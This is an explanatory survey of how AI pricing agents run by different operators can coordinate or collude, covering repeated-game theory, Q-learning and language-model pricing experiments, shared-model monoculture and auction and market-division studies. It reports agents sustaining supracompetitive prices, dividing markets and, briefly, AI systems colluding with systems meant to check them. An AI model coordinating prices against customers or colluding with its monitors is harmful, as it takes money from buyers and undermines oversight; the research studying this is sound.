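# Collusion and coordination among AI agents run by different operators

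## What collusion between separately run agents is

Collusion among AI agents is coordination that benefits the agents, or the people and firms behind them, at the expense of others, such as customers, rival sellers, or the platform on which they trade. In the textbook case, several shops let software set their prices, the programs stop undercutting one another, and shoppers pay more. Economists have had a theory of this conduct among human managers since the 1960s, and most of it carries over to programs, except that no manager has to intend the collusion. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, imagined two competing firms, such as booksellers, that each adopt a learning program without knowing that the other has done so. Neither manager understands the program well enough to predict its prices. After a while prices settle above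 their old level, profits rise, and each manager independently decides to keep the software. Harrington assumed that this can happen and left open how easily it happens in markets as complicated as real ones.

An operator is the person or firm that deploys an agent and gives it its instructions. Agents are independently deployed when they have different operators and no common controller. If a company runs a hundred copies of one agent, all with the same goal, the copies have no rivalry to overcome. Their cooperation shows what the software can do, but it is much weaker evidence that agents with competing instructions would also cooperate. Copies can still cause problems in a market when their operator presents them as unrelated. Accounts that look independent but have one controller are usually called Sybil identities.

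Some cases fall between having one operator and having several. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic set up a week-long classified-ads market for 69 of its employees. Each employee had a Claude agent whose instructions came from an interview about what that person wanted to buy and sell. The agents bargained without asking the employees for approval and struck 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. The employees had separate interests, but Anthropic wrote the set-up and ran all the agents in its own workspace. Laboratory simulations have the same weakness, because they also use separate instructions in place of separate operators.

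### With and without messages

Agents can coordinate tacitly, by watching and responding to each other's actions, or explicitly, by exchanging messages, offers or promises. A seller's agent coordinates tacitly if it posts a price of 2.10, sees its rivals move to 2.10 and stays there, and explicitly if it writes to them proposing that nobody go below 2.10. Tacit coordination can produce an outcome that resembles a cartel's, but Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) pointed out in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that what economists call tacit collusion need not be collusion in the legal sense, since the parties may never communicate.

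For AI agents, it may be harder to decide what counts as collusion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that such agents may communicate in forms very unlike human speech, and that their choices can also match because of a common cause. Two agents running on the same model might post the same price because they respond to the same situation in the same way, without communicating or watching each other. Whether this counts as coordination is debatable, though the customer pays the same price either way.

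Harrington defines collusion as firms using strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a high price and punish it for departing from it. A high price alone is not enough, since a government price floor also raises prices above the competitive level without any collusion. This distinction matters for interpreting experiments. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, a study of language models that set prices against each other, Lee (2026) notes a dispute over whether the high prices in earlier simulations reflected coordination or only learning programs that had explored too few alternatives. Harrington's definition is more useful for judging whether a high price would survive a rival's attempt to undercut it, but the broad definition, which looks at who benefits and who loses, is better for assessing harm.

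### Collusion and useful cooperation

People mostly want AI agents to cooperate, and Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of agents by whether cooperation was wanted. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In one of their experiments, two language models controlled vehicles that had to clear a path for an ambulance. After the researchers trained one model on American rules (yield to the right) and the other on Indian rules (yield to the left), the pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained versions. Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ but overlap. They end up with an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for the others, as when people overfish a shared lake. In collusion, by contrast, the agents cooperate successfully where other people needed them to compete.

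Progress on one problem can therefore worsen another. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, but they don't predict the same for collusion, where the agents' interests conflict with the desired outcome. Their category of collusion also extends beyond markets to cases where an AI system cooperates with another system it is supposed to check, even when one company runs both.

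In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) list separating harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation as an open problem, and warn that penalizing all coordination would deter the legitimate kind. Suppose two delivery firms' agents swap time slots so that neither firm's van runs half empty. Both firms save money and no customer is worse off. If the same agents then agree which neighbourhoods each firm will leave to the other, their messages might look almost identical, but households in each neighbourhood now have only one firm bidding for their business. The form of the messages isn't enough to distinguish the two agreements, so one has to find out who is harmed.

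### What the agents have in common

Agents without a common controller still need something to coordinate on or through. They may share any of the following, and often share several.

- Visible prices. If every seller can read every other seller's price, each can match a rise and notice a cut.
- A model. Rival firms may build on the same language model, whose habits then appear on several sides of the market. A market whose sellers all run on one model is homogeneous; a mixed market has sellers on different models.
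- A vendor or platform. Competitors may buy their pricing software from one supplier or sell through one marketplace, and that company's system can then influence all of them.
- A message channel or workspace. Agents that can write to each other, or to a document they all read, can make offers and promises.
- A reputation record, meaning stored ratings or reports about an agent's past conduct that other agents can read. It lets an agent treat a stranger according to how that stranger treated others.

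Technical standards increasingly provide channels and records that agents run by different operators could use to coordinate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools. Agent2Agent (A2A) handles messages between agents. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a common language that lets agents from different vendors discover each other's capabilities and manage joint tasks without seeing each other's internal state. Payment can run over x402, which settles a charge within an ordinary web request and response. ERC-8004, which went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, gives agents a portable identity and a public record of client ratings, and defines a registry for independent checks of their work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) places ERC-8004 between the messaging standards and the payment layer,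 where it helps an agent decide whether to deal with another agent it doesn't know. The paper counted more than 170,000 registered agents by mid-May 2026, but most of the registrations were placeholders and the ratings were cheap to fake. None of these protocols includes instructions to collude, but A2A can carry an offer to fix prices as easily as a purchase order.

### Why rivals can hold a price up

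A high price is hard to sustain in a single round of competition. If three sellers charge a lot, the fourth does best by charging somewhat less and taking their customers. Each seller has the same incentive, so prices fall until no seller gains by changing its own price alone. Economists call this competitive price the one-round Nash equilibrium. It is lower than the monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' joint profit.

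Repetition changes sellers' incentives because today's price can affect what rivals do tomorrow. Harrington gives a simple strategy for keeping prices high. Each seller starts at the high price and stays there as long as everyone else does. If anyone ever charges less, all sellers charge the competitive price from then on, so an undercutter gains once and loses in every later round.

For this to work, the sellers need a common target. Ivaldi and colleagues note that a focal price, one that every seller can choose without discussion, becomes less obvious as the number of sellers grows and as they differ more from one another. Sellers also need a way to detect deviations. Suppose each sees only its own sales, and demand sometimes vanishes for reasons unrelated to anyone's price. A seller with no customers then cannot tell whether demand has vanished or a rival has undercut it. It has to start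 a price war in both cases, because otherwise a rival could cheat and blame the market. As a result, price wars break out even when no seller has cheated. In Ivaldi and colleagues' two-seller version of this model, the scheme fails once the chance of a round without demand exceeds one half.

Finally, the punishment has to be credible, meaning that sellers must find it in their own interest to carry it out when the time comes. A permanent return to competitive pricing is credible because the competitive price is each seller's best reply when the others charge it too.

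The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to next round's profit relative to this round's. If *n* sellers with equal costs collude on the price of an identical product, each earns 1/*n* of the collusive profit in every round. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one round and earns nothing afterwards, because competition in identical goods then drives profit to zero. Ivaldi and colleagues show that keeping to the high price pays if δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.50 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four.

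### A worked example with four sellers

Real products are rarely identical, and most simulations of pricing agents use a market in which customers have some attachment to particular sellers. Lee's version has four of them. Each customer buys from one seller or buys nothing, and seller *i*'s share of customers is

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{(a-p_j)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

where *p* is a price, *a* = 2 is the quality of every product, *a*₀ = 0 is the value of buying nothing, and μ = 0.25 governs how strongly customers prefer one product to another regardless of price. Economists call this logit demand. A unit costs 1 to make, so a seller's profit per round is (*p* − 1) times its share. The first two rows of the table are Lee's benchmarks; the other two follow from the formula.

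| Situation | Price | Profit of that seller | Profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four charge the competitive price | 1.33 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| All four charge the monopoly price | 2.05 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| One seller makes its best undercut, three stay at 2.05 | 1.61 | 0.355 | 0.103 |
| All four charge 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

Moving from the competitive price of 1.33 to the monopoly price of 2.05 raises the four sellers' joint profit by about 0.48 per round. It lowers consumer surplus, the standard measure of what buyers gain from trading, by about 0.66. Buyers lose more than sellers gain because nearly a quarter of buyers buy nothing at the monopoly price, compared with fewer than one in fifty at the competitive price.

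Now consider a seller at 2.05 that is tempted to cut. The best price for it, if the other three stay put, is about 1.61. Its share jumps from 19% to 59% and its profit from 0.201 to 0.355. If the others then return to the competitive price for good, it earns 0.082 in every later round. Staying put is at least as good when

$$\frac{0.201}{1-\delta}\;\geq\;0.355+\frac{0.082\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

The left side is 0.201 in every round, with later rounds discounted. The right side is one round of undercutting followed by competitive profit forever. Solving for the discount factor gives

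$$\delta\;\geq\;\frac{0.355-0.201}{0.355-0.082}\approx 0.56$$

The numerator is the undercutter's gain in the round when it cheats, and the denominator is the drop in its profit from that round to the punishment rounds. The threshold rises with the gain from cheating and falls as the punishment gets harsher. With two sellers instead of four, the threshold is about 0.39, which fits the general rule that fewer competitors collude more easily.

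A threshold of 0.56 is easy to meet. It corresponds to an interest rate of about 78% per round, and the real rate for software that changes prices daily or hourly is a tiny fraction of that. So impatience is unlikely to stop pricing agents from colluding. How quickly rivals respond, and for how long, matters more. If they take ten rounds to react, the undercutter collects its 0.355 ten times and the required discount factor rises to 0.94. A single round of punishment at the competitive price costs the cheat about 0.12, less than the 0.154 it gained, so even a perfectly patient seller would cheat. Two rounds are enough if δ is above roughly 0.74.

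All of this shows only that a collusive strategy would be profitable. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory identifies the outcomes an industry could sustain but does little to predict which one it will reach. Lee's agents see only a table of recent results and an instruction to maximize profit over an unknown number of rounds. They never see the demand formula or a discount factor. Once the market had settled, two of the four models seldom cut their price in response to a new undercut. A market like that may have high prices without the punishment scheme that Harrington's definition requires.

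### The collusion index

Researchers usually summarize such experiments in one number, the collusion index. It is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture:

$$\Delta=\frac{\pi-\pi^{N}}{\pi^{M}-\pi^{N}}$$

Here π is the average profit per seller, π^N is the competitive profit and π^M is the monopoly profit. An index of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. In Lee's market, an average profit of 0.141 gives an index of about 0.5.

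The index measures profit, which falls again once prices pass the monopoly level, so a low value does not always indicate competition. If all four sellers charge 3.00, more than twice the competitive price, about 93% of customers buy nothing, each seller earns 0.034, and the index is about −0.40. Near 2.71 the index is almost exactly 0, the same as at the competitive price of 1.33. This matters for language models because some drift above the monopoly price and stay there. Lee therefore also reports a price index, built the same way but from prices, which is 0 at 1.33, 1 at 2.05 and about 2.3 at 3.00. A low profit index with a price index well above 1 means that the sellers have priced well above the monopoly level, which hurts both them and their customers.

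## Coordinating through prices that everyone can see

Competitors can see a posted price as soon as customers can, so a pricing agent can raise or cut its price and see how its rivals respond.

### One pricing round

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, printed the text that their pricing agents read and wrote, so a single round is easy to follow. Two sellers compete, each through its own agent. Every round is a fresh call to a language model, which remembers nothing except what the text tells it. The agent reads:

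- an instruction to maximize the seller's profit in the long run;
- the cost of one unit and a price above which nobody will buy;
- its own notes from the round before, in one file for plans and one for insights;
- up to 100 past rounds, with both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit.

The agent is not told how demand works, what the rival earns, or that the rival is also software. It writes down its observations, rewrites both files and sets a price. The simulation then calculates sales, adds the result to the history and starts the next round. In a test with a single seller, agents found the best price in all 12 runs when they kept their notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased the notes after every round.

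Part of the history from one sample run, with a unit cost of 1, looks like this:

| Round | Own price | Rival's price | Own sales | Own profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 70.5 | 52.9 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 74.8 | 48.6 |
| 6 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 21.5 | 24.8 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 32.9 | 31.3 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 39.2 | 33.4 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 40.8 | 32.7 |

Undercutting was very profitable in rounds 4 and 5, but the rival kept lowering its price, and by round 8 the two sellers charged the same. The agent's notes still recommended pricing 0.25 to 0.50 below the rival, which is good advice only if the rival doesn't lower its price in response. Under the demand formula, if the rival stayed at 1.80, the agent's best cut would be to about 1.61, which would raise its profit only from 32.7 to 36.4. If the rival then matched 1.61, each would earn 27.6. So the cut gains 3.7 once and costs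 5.1 in every round of matched prices that follows. An agent can learn this without the formula, because both results are in its history two rounds after a cut.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Most later work on pricing agents starts from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their sellers used Q-learning, a method in which a program begins with no knowledge of the market and keeps a table of how well each choice has worked. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the market. Two sellers each choose among 15 prices, so there are 225 possible pairs of prices in the previous round. An agent's table has a row for each pair and a column for each price it could charge next. Suppose it saw the pair *s*, charged *p* and earned π. It then updates one cell:

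$$Q(s,p)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here *s′* is the new pair of prices, δ = 0.95 is the discount factor, and α = 0.15 sets how far one round moves the estimate. The agent charges the price with the highest entry in the current row, but early in training it often picks a price at random.

The rival's replies affect the agent's estimates through the last term. If low prices usually follow a cut, the row that the agent lands in after cutting has low entries, and these lower the estimate for the cut even though nobody programmed a punishment.

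Calvano and colleagues found that such agents consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one agent cut its price, a limited period of punishment followed, and then prices gradually returned to a high level. The result held when the sellers had different costs or demand, when the number of sellers changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty. In the rebuilt market, 1,024 pairs of agents ended with prices that were, on average, about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92. Each pair had trained for two million rounds. Fish and colleagues give long, costly training as one reason to doubt that firms would use such programs.

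### Strategy or poor learning

Several economists suspect that agents like these charge high prices because they have failed to discover that undercutting pays, not because they deter it, as Harrington's definition of collusion requires. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarize their case. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) studied agents that care only about the current round. When these agents also learned what they would have earned at prices they had not charged, prices fell to the competitive level. Abada and Lambin (2023) similarly traced the high prices to the way the agents explore.

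To tell whether agents keep prices high by deterring each other or because they explored too little, researchers typically force a price cut. They let a pair of agents settle, then lower one agent's price for a single round. If the agents are deterring each other, the rival should cut its own price enough to make the undercut unprofitable, and prices should then recover. Agents that had merely explored too little would have no particular reason to respond this way.

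Q-learning agents pass this test. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched off learning and forced one seller in each of 1,024 pairs to cut its price. The rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average. In 98% of pairs, both sellers returned to their old pattern, after about five rounds on average. The cut lost money for the seller that made it in 92% of pairs.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) object that strategies with no reward or punishment in them can produce the same picture, so that a proper test would have to try every possible deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso went a good way towards doing so, and their results are hard to square with deterrence:

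- They forced one seller's price up to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival responded with the same kind of price drop as after a cut, although nobody had undercut it. Epivent and Lambin had seen this before them.
- In 914 pairs, prices went back to the same pattern from any starting point whatever, so the recovery after a cut reveals nothing specific about cuts.
- They computed the most profitable deviation against each partner, in place of the single-round cut that the standard test uses. It raised profit by 17.5% on average.
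- They matched agents with partners from other training runs. The average price fell from 67% of the way to the monopoly price to 13%.

The threat is weak because an agent could still gain 17.5% by deviating. The agents in this market keep prices high mostly because they never try the profitable deviation. However, Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions ended in an equilibrium along the path the agents actually followed, and the new audit does not dispute that figure. In a later paper, they also noted that the high prices depend on the discount factor, as they should if the agents weigh future losses against a present gain.

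Q-learning does not rule out real punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote punishment rules by hand and fitted them into the same table. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a Q-learning seller settled on a simple rule of punishing a deviation for one round and then forgiving it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learners hold a high price without punishment, and others under which they punish forever.

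How fragile the high price is depends on which explanation is right. A seller with a real punishment strategy keeps it when it faces a new rival, but coordination that exists only within one pair breaks when either firm replaces its software, at least until the new pair has learned. When Calvano and colleagues paired the algorithms with new partners and let them keep learning, the collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

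### Language models as sellers

Language models need no such training, which removes one of the main reasons to think the problem is only theoretical. Fish and colleagues first tested five models, each as the only seller. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once over concerns about manipulating prices. The researchers then had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds in the market used by Calvano and colleagues.

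The experiment used two instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both instructions were to make long-run profit the top priority and to explore different strategies. The *profit wording* added a ban on anything that undermines profitability. The *undercutting wording* allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included a note that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither wording included anything about colluding, retaliating or avoiding price wars.

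Prices settled above the competitive level under both wordings. The profit wording led to clearly higher prices, in some runs above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. The August 2026 version of the paper gives these averages for other treatments over the last 50 rounds. The collusion index is calculated from the profits.

| Sellers | Price | Profit per seller | Collusion index |
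|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording | 1.69 | 28.6 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, same, told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.3 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit wording | 1.79 | 27.2 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 | 1 |

The GPT-5.2 runs date from February 2026, two years after the original runs, so the result does not depend on a weak early model. With the undercutting wording, GPT-5.2 charged more than GPT-4 but earned less. Prices well above the monopoly level in a few runs may explain this, since the median price was only 1.72.

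The difference between the two wordings is a problem for any firm that wants to stay out of trouble, because nothing in the profit wording looks suspicious. The agents' knowledge doesn't explain the difference, since agents with either wording said in 20 out of 20 trials that a price below the competitor's typically sells more. In theory, telling agents to prefer earlier profit should have weakened collusion, but it hardly changed prices. These agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars as those of agents given only the undercutting wording.

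Fish and colleagues paired an agent whose instructions had the profit wording with one whose instructions had the undercutting wording. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the undercutting wording charged less than the other and earned more. A firm that expects its rival to use the profit wording therefore has a reason to use the undercutting wording instead, which ought to limit how far these high prices spread.

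#### Fear of price wars

The agents' notes suggest that avoiding a price war was a motive. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. This is a tiny share, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues ran an experiment on the notes. They reset the simulation to an early round, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and let it choose a price again.

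Over 3,024 such trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average, compared with a monopoly markup of 0.92. The increase was 0.058 for agents with the undercutting wording and 0.020 for those with the profit wording, which seem to have been wary of price wars already. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Erasing the insights could also have affected prices, but it can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved them in opposite directions. I think this is good evidence that the notes influence the price, though the effect is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

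It is less clear whether the agents carry out the punishment they seem to fear. Fish and colleagues estimated how each seller's price moved with both sellers' prices in the previous round. With the profit wording, when a rival's price was 1.00 lower, a seller's next price was about 0.10 lower, and roughly half of any change carried over into the next round. With the undercutting wording, the response was only about 0.02. Fish and colleagues read this as consistent with reward and punishment, but responses this small would be too weak to deter undercutting. If both sellers were charging the monopoly price, a one-round cut to 1.66 would bring the undercutter an extra 7.4 in profit. If the rival replied as the profit-wording estimate implies, and the undercutter went straight back to the monopoly price, the undercutter would lose only about 2.6 in total over the following rounds.

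The estimate comes from ordinary fluctuations, and agents might respond much more harshly to a sudden large price cut. Fish and colleagues did not force such a cut, so their experiment lacks the test that caused so much trouble for Q-learning. Lee's finding that two of four models seldom responded to a new undercut is consistent with the small estimate.

#### Auctions

Agents can coordinate through bids as well as prices. Fish and colleagues also had two agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid. In a single round, competition should push both bids up to the item's full value. After each round, each agent learned whether it had won and what bid would have been enough to win.

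When the instructions included a note that lower bids mean lower payments, agents earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value. Two bidders would earn that much if both bid about 77% of the value and each won half the time. When the note was instead that higher bids win more often, agents bid almost the full value and earned 0.6%. The experiment was small, with 12 runs of each version, but in it a single clause in the instructions determined whether the agents competed.

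### Dividing products without a word

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing products between them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models that are now old, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two firms could each make products A and B. They chose how much of each to produce, and each product's price was 100 minus half its total supply. One firm made A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the other had the costs reversed. Both agents saw past market prices and their own market shares, but could not exchange messages.

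If each firm chose its best output given the other's, it would still supply about 36% of the product that costs it more to make. In a representative GPT-4.1 run, each firm became the only supplier of one product, and consumer surplus fell to about 73% of its level without coordination. The split also appeared with costs of 49 and 50, when specializing would barely reduce the firms' costs. One agent wrote in its notes that it should watch for its competitor returning to one product or retaliating in the other.

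Unfortunately, the instructions gave the agents a hint by saying that making very little or none of a product could be justified if it earned more. Many of the six models divided the products, but only a few held back output enough to hurt buyers. Nobody forced a firm back into the market it had left, so it is only a guess that retaliation kept it out.

### Changing what sellers can see

If agents coordinate through visible prices, hiding the prices should weaken the coordination. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, mostly with Gemini 3 Flash. They began with agents built like those of Fish and colleagues, which priced close to the monopoly level, and changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's price cut the price index roughly in half, as did replacing the round-by-round history with a summary of how each price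 had performed. When they made both changes and also had the agent choose a range of prices, with a probability for each, every 50 rounds, the index dropped to 0.13. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and individual runs varied a lot.

The agents' notes changed along with their prices. When agents had full histories and could see the rival's prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed the rival. When they had summaries and couldn't see the rival's prices, only 3–6% did, and the agents wrote instead about which prices had earned them money. This fits the idea that agents need to watch each other to coordinate.

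The paper also shows that language models can keep prices up where most older programs do not. In a harsher market, where the cheapest seller takes every customer, the researchers paired seven conventional learning programs in all 28 combinations, and 25 of the pairs ended at competitive prices. One of the seven was designed to maximize profit over many rounds, so patience alone does not produce high prices. Agents built like those of Fish and colleagues kept prices so high there that buyers retained only 15% of the available surplus. With summaries and hidden prices, buyers retained 95%.

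In one run that bears on the dispute about punishment, two differently built agents shared this market and could see each other's prices. In the last 100 rounds, the first agent always charged the highest possible price. The second matched that price two-thirds of the time, undercut it slightly the rest of the time and took 66% of the profit. The first agent never retaliated. Although this is only a single run, it shows that a high price can survive repeated undercutting without punishment, here because one seller tolerated it. When the researchers hid the first agent's prices from the second, the second worked out from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices. The average market price fell from 0.36 to 0.26, still well above the unit cost of 0.10.

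The researchers ran both sides of every market described so far. For separately owned firms, the clearest evidence on visible prices comes from human managers. In 1993 the Danish competition authority, hoping to encourage competition, began to publish the prices that individual producers actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard reported in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that average prices of those grades rose by 15–20% within a year. They found little evidence that a business upturn or a shortage of capacity explained the rise, and concluded that publication had probably made it easier for the producers to coordinate.

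## Rivals that run on the same model

Sellers that watch each other's prices usually need some rounds to reach a common price, but sellers whose agents run on the same language model may start with the same price. In Lee's experiment, agents on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened at 3.00 in all 220 cases, and agents on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 opened at 2.50 in all 220. The agents had no price history yet and could not send messages.

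A shared model can align rivals' choices in two ways. Both agents may simply respond to the same situation with the same answer. Each may also predict the other well, because the other decides in the same way. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a study of coordination games, makes this distinction when it classifies players' reasons. Some choose the first answer that comes to mind, while others choose the answer they expect to come to the other player's mind.

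Shared defaults and good predictions of each other's behavior could both help a cartel. Sellers that can't talk need a target price, and a shared default gives them one. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal condition for this: if all players find the same options salient, and something breaks any ties, a single option can stand out for everyone. Good predictions would then help keep the price high, since each seller would know how its rival responds to a price cut.

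The evidence for matching defaults is much stronger than the evidence for prediction. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites earlier work in which models from the same family converged on the same choice more often when they could not communicate, but either matching defaults or prediction could explain that result. The instructions to Lee's agents did not mention the software their rivals used, so an agent had no special reason to expect a rival to be a copy of itself.

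### When identical choices backfire

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that made the same choice from a huge range of options. In one experiment, 30 agents came online at the same moment to build a game together. Eighteen of them each created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

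A duplicate branch name is easy to fix, but other duplicate choices cause more serious problems. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth, with no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Frequent requests would have worked well for a single agent if the others had sent them less often.

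Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The agents could talk to each other. They settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once, which badly reduced their rewards. Anthropic gives no counts for this game. In a market, this would be a price war, which customers would welcome. But when Anthropic removed all direct communication from a pricing game with three to eight agents, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

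Anthropic ran all these agents itself, on its own models and often with identical instructions. It expects agents outside the lab to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude, but still to behave more alike than people would.

*The Symmetry Trap* offers a theory of this kind of failure for games in which players do best by choosing differently. It proves that learning agents that start out identical stay identical in such games. They end up randomizing in the same way, and agents that differ avoid this outcome only if their differences exceed a certain size. Suppose two agents each need one of two delivery slots. If both choose at random, they pick the same slot half the time, whereas agents with different habits might never do so.

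A shared model should therefore help sellers agree on a price more than it helps them decide who serves which customers. In Lin and colleagues' study, firms running on the same model did divide two products between them, but their costs differed, so each had an obvious product to keep.

### A shared adviser that learns from its customers

Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, modelled two competing sellers that take pricing advice from the same language model. Each round, each seller charges either a high or a low price. With the model's profitability parameter *r* set to 1.5 (it can lie anywhere between 1 and 2), a seller's profit is:

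| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Seller charges low | 3.5 | 2.0 |

A seller earns 0.5 more by charging the low price, whatever the rival does. Independent sellers that understood this would each charge the low price and earn 2.0.

In each round, the language model has the same hidden leaning for both sellers, towards high prices with probability θ and towards low prices otherwise. Each seller receives and follows advice that matches this leaning with probability ρ, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity. From time to time, the provider retrains the model on both sellers' results. This raises θ if sellers earned more on average after high-price advice than after low-price advice.

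This comparison can make the high price look better than it is. With θ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, a seller that receives high-price advice earns 2.73 on average, because its rival probably received the same advice. A seller that receives low-price advice earns 2.27, because its rival was probably told to price low too. Retraining therefore pushes the model towards high prices, even though each seller that received high-price advice would have earned more by ignoring it. At ρ = 0.7, the two sellers' advice differs more often, and the averages are 2.37 for high-price advice and 2.63 for low-price advice. Retraining then pushes prices down.

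High prices can last only if fidelity exceeds a threshold:

$$\rho_c=\frac{1+\sqrt{(2-r)/r}}{2}$$

For *r* = 1.5, the threshold is about 0.79. Below it, the model always ends up recommending low prices. Above it, the outcome depends on the model's initial leaning. At ρ = 0.9, a model that starts with θ below about 0.08 drifts to low prices, because its rare high-price recommendations usually go to only one seller, who then loses customers. A model that starts above 0.08 moves towards θ of about 0.92. It stops short of 1 because an occasional low price earns 3.5 when nearly all recommendations are for high prices. Cao and Hu point out that these occasional low prices would make the collusion harder to detect. With perfect fidelity, every starting point strictly between 0 and 1 leads to high prices.

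Retraining less often makes the result more predictable because each batch of data is larger and so less noisy. Noise can move a model out of the high-price region. The range of starting points with an uncertain outcome shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size.

Cao and Hu's revised version, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, emphasizes that competition benefits from anything that weakens the link between the model's leaning and sellers' prices, such as using several providers or following the advice less often. In the example with ρ = 0.9, if each seller ignored the advice 30% of the time and flipped a coin instead, effective fidelity would be 0.78, just below the threshold.

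The theory is weakest on retraining. Cao and Hu note that major providers collect user data by default, and that sellers show that advice worked by continuing to follow it. But collecting this data is very different from comparing sellers' profits at high and low prices, and the Anthropic policy they cite concerned consumer accounts. They also treat a low sampling temperature, a setting that makes output less random, as high fidelity. Yet rivals send the model different costs and histories, so even a model with no randomness could give them different prices.

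*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* studies firms that use algorithms to set a price for each customer. Firms that use similar data or build on similar pre-trained models make correlated predictions about what customers will pay, and higher correlation makes consumers worse off. As consumers become more price-sensitive, firms have more incentive to give up accuracy for coordination, so a firm might choose the model its rival uses over a more accurate one.

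### Four models in one market

Lee directly tested whether sellers collude less when they run on different models, using the cheapest model available from each of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum. Each agent saw the last 20 rounds, along with its own plan and insight from the previous round, which were limited to 40 words each.

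Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with four sellers in every market. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds and measured the last 50. A run counted as settled if at most five of those rounds included a price change of more than half a cent. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average index of the same-model markets | Average price | Runs that settled |
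|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
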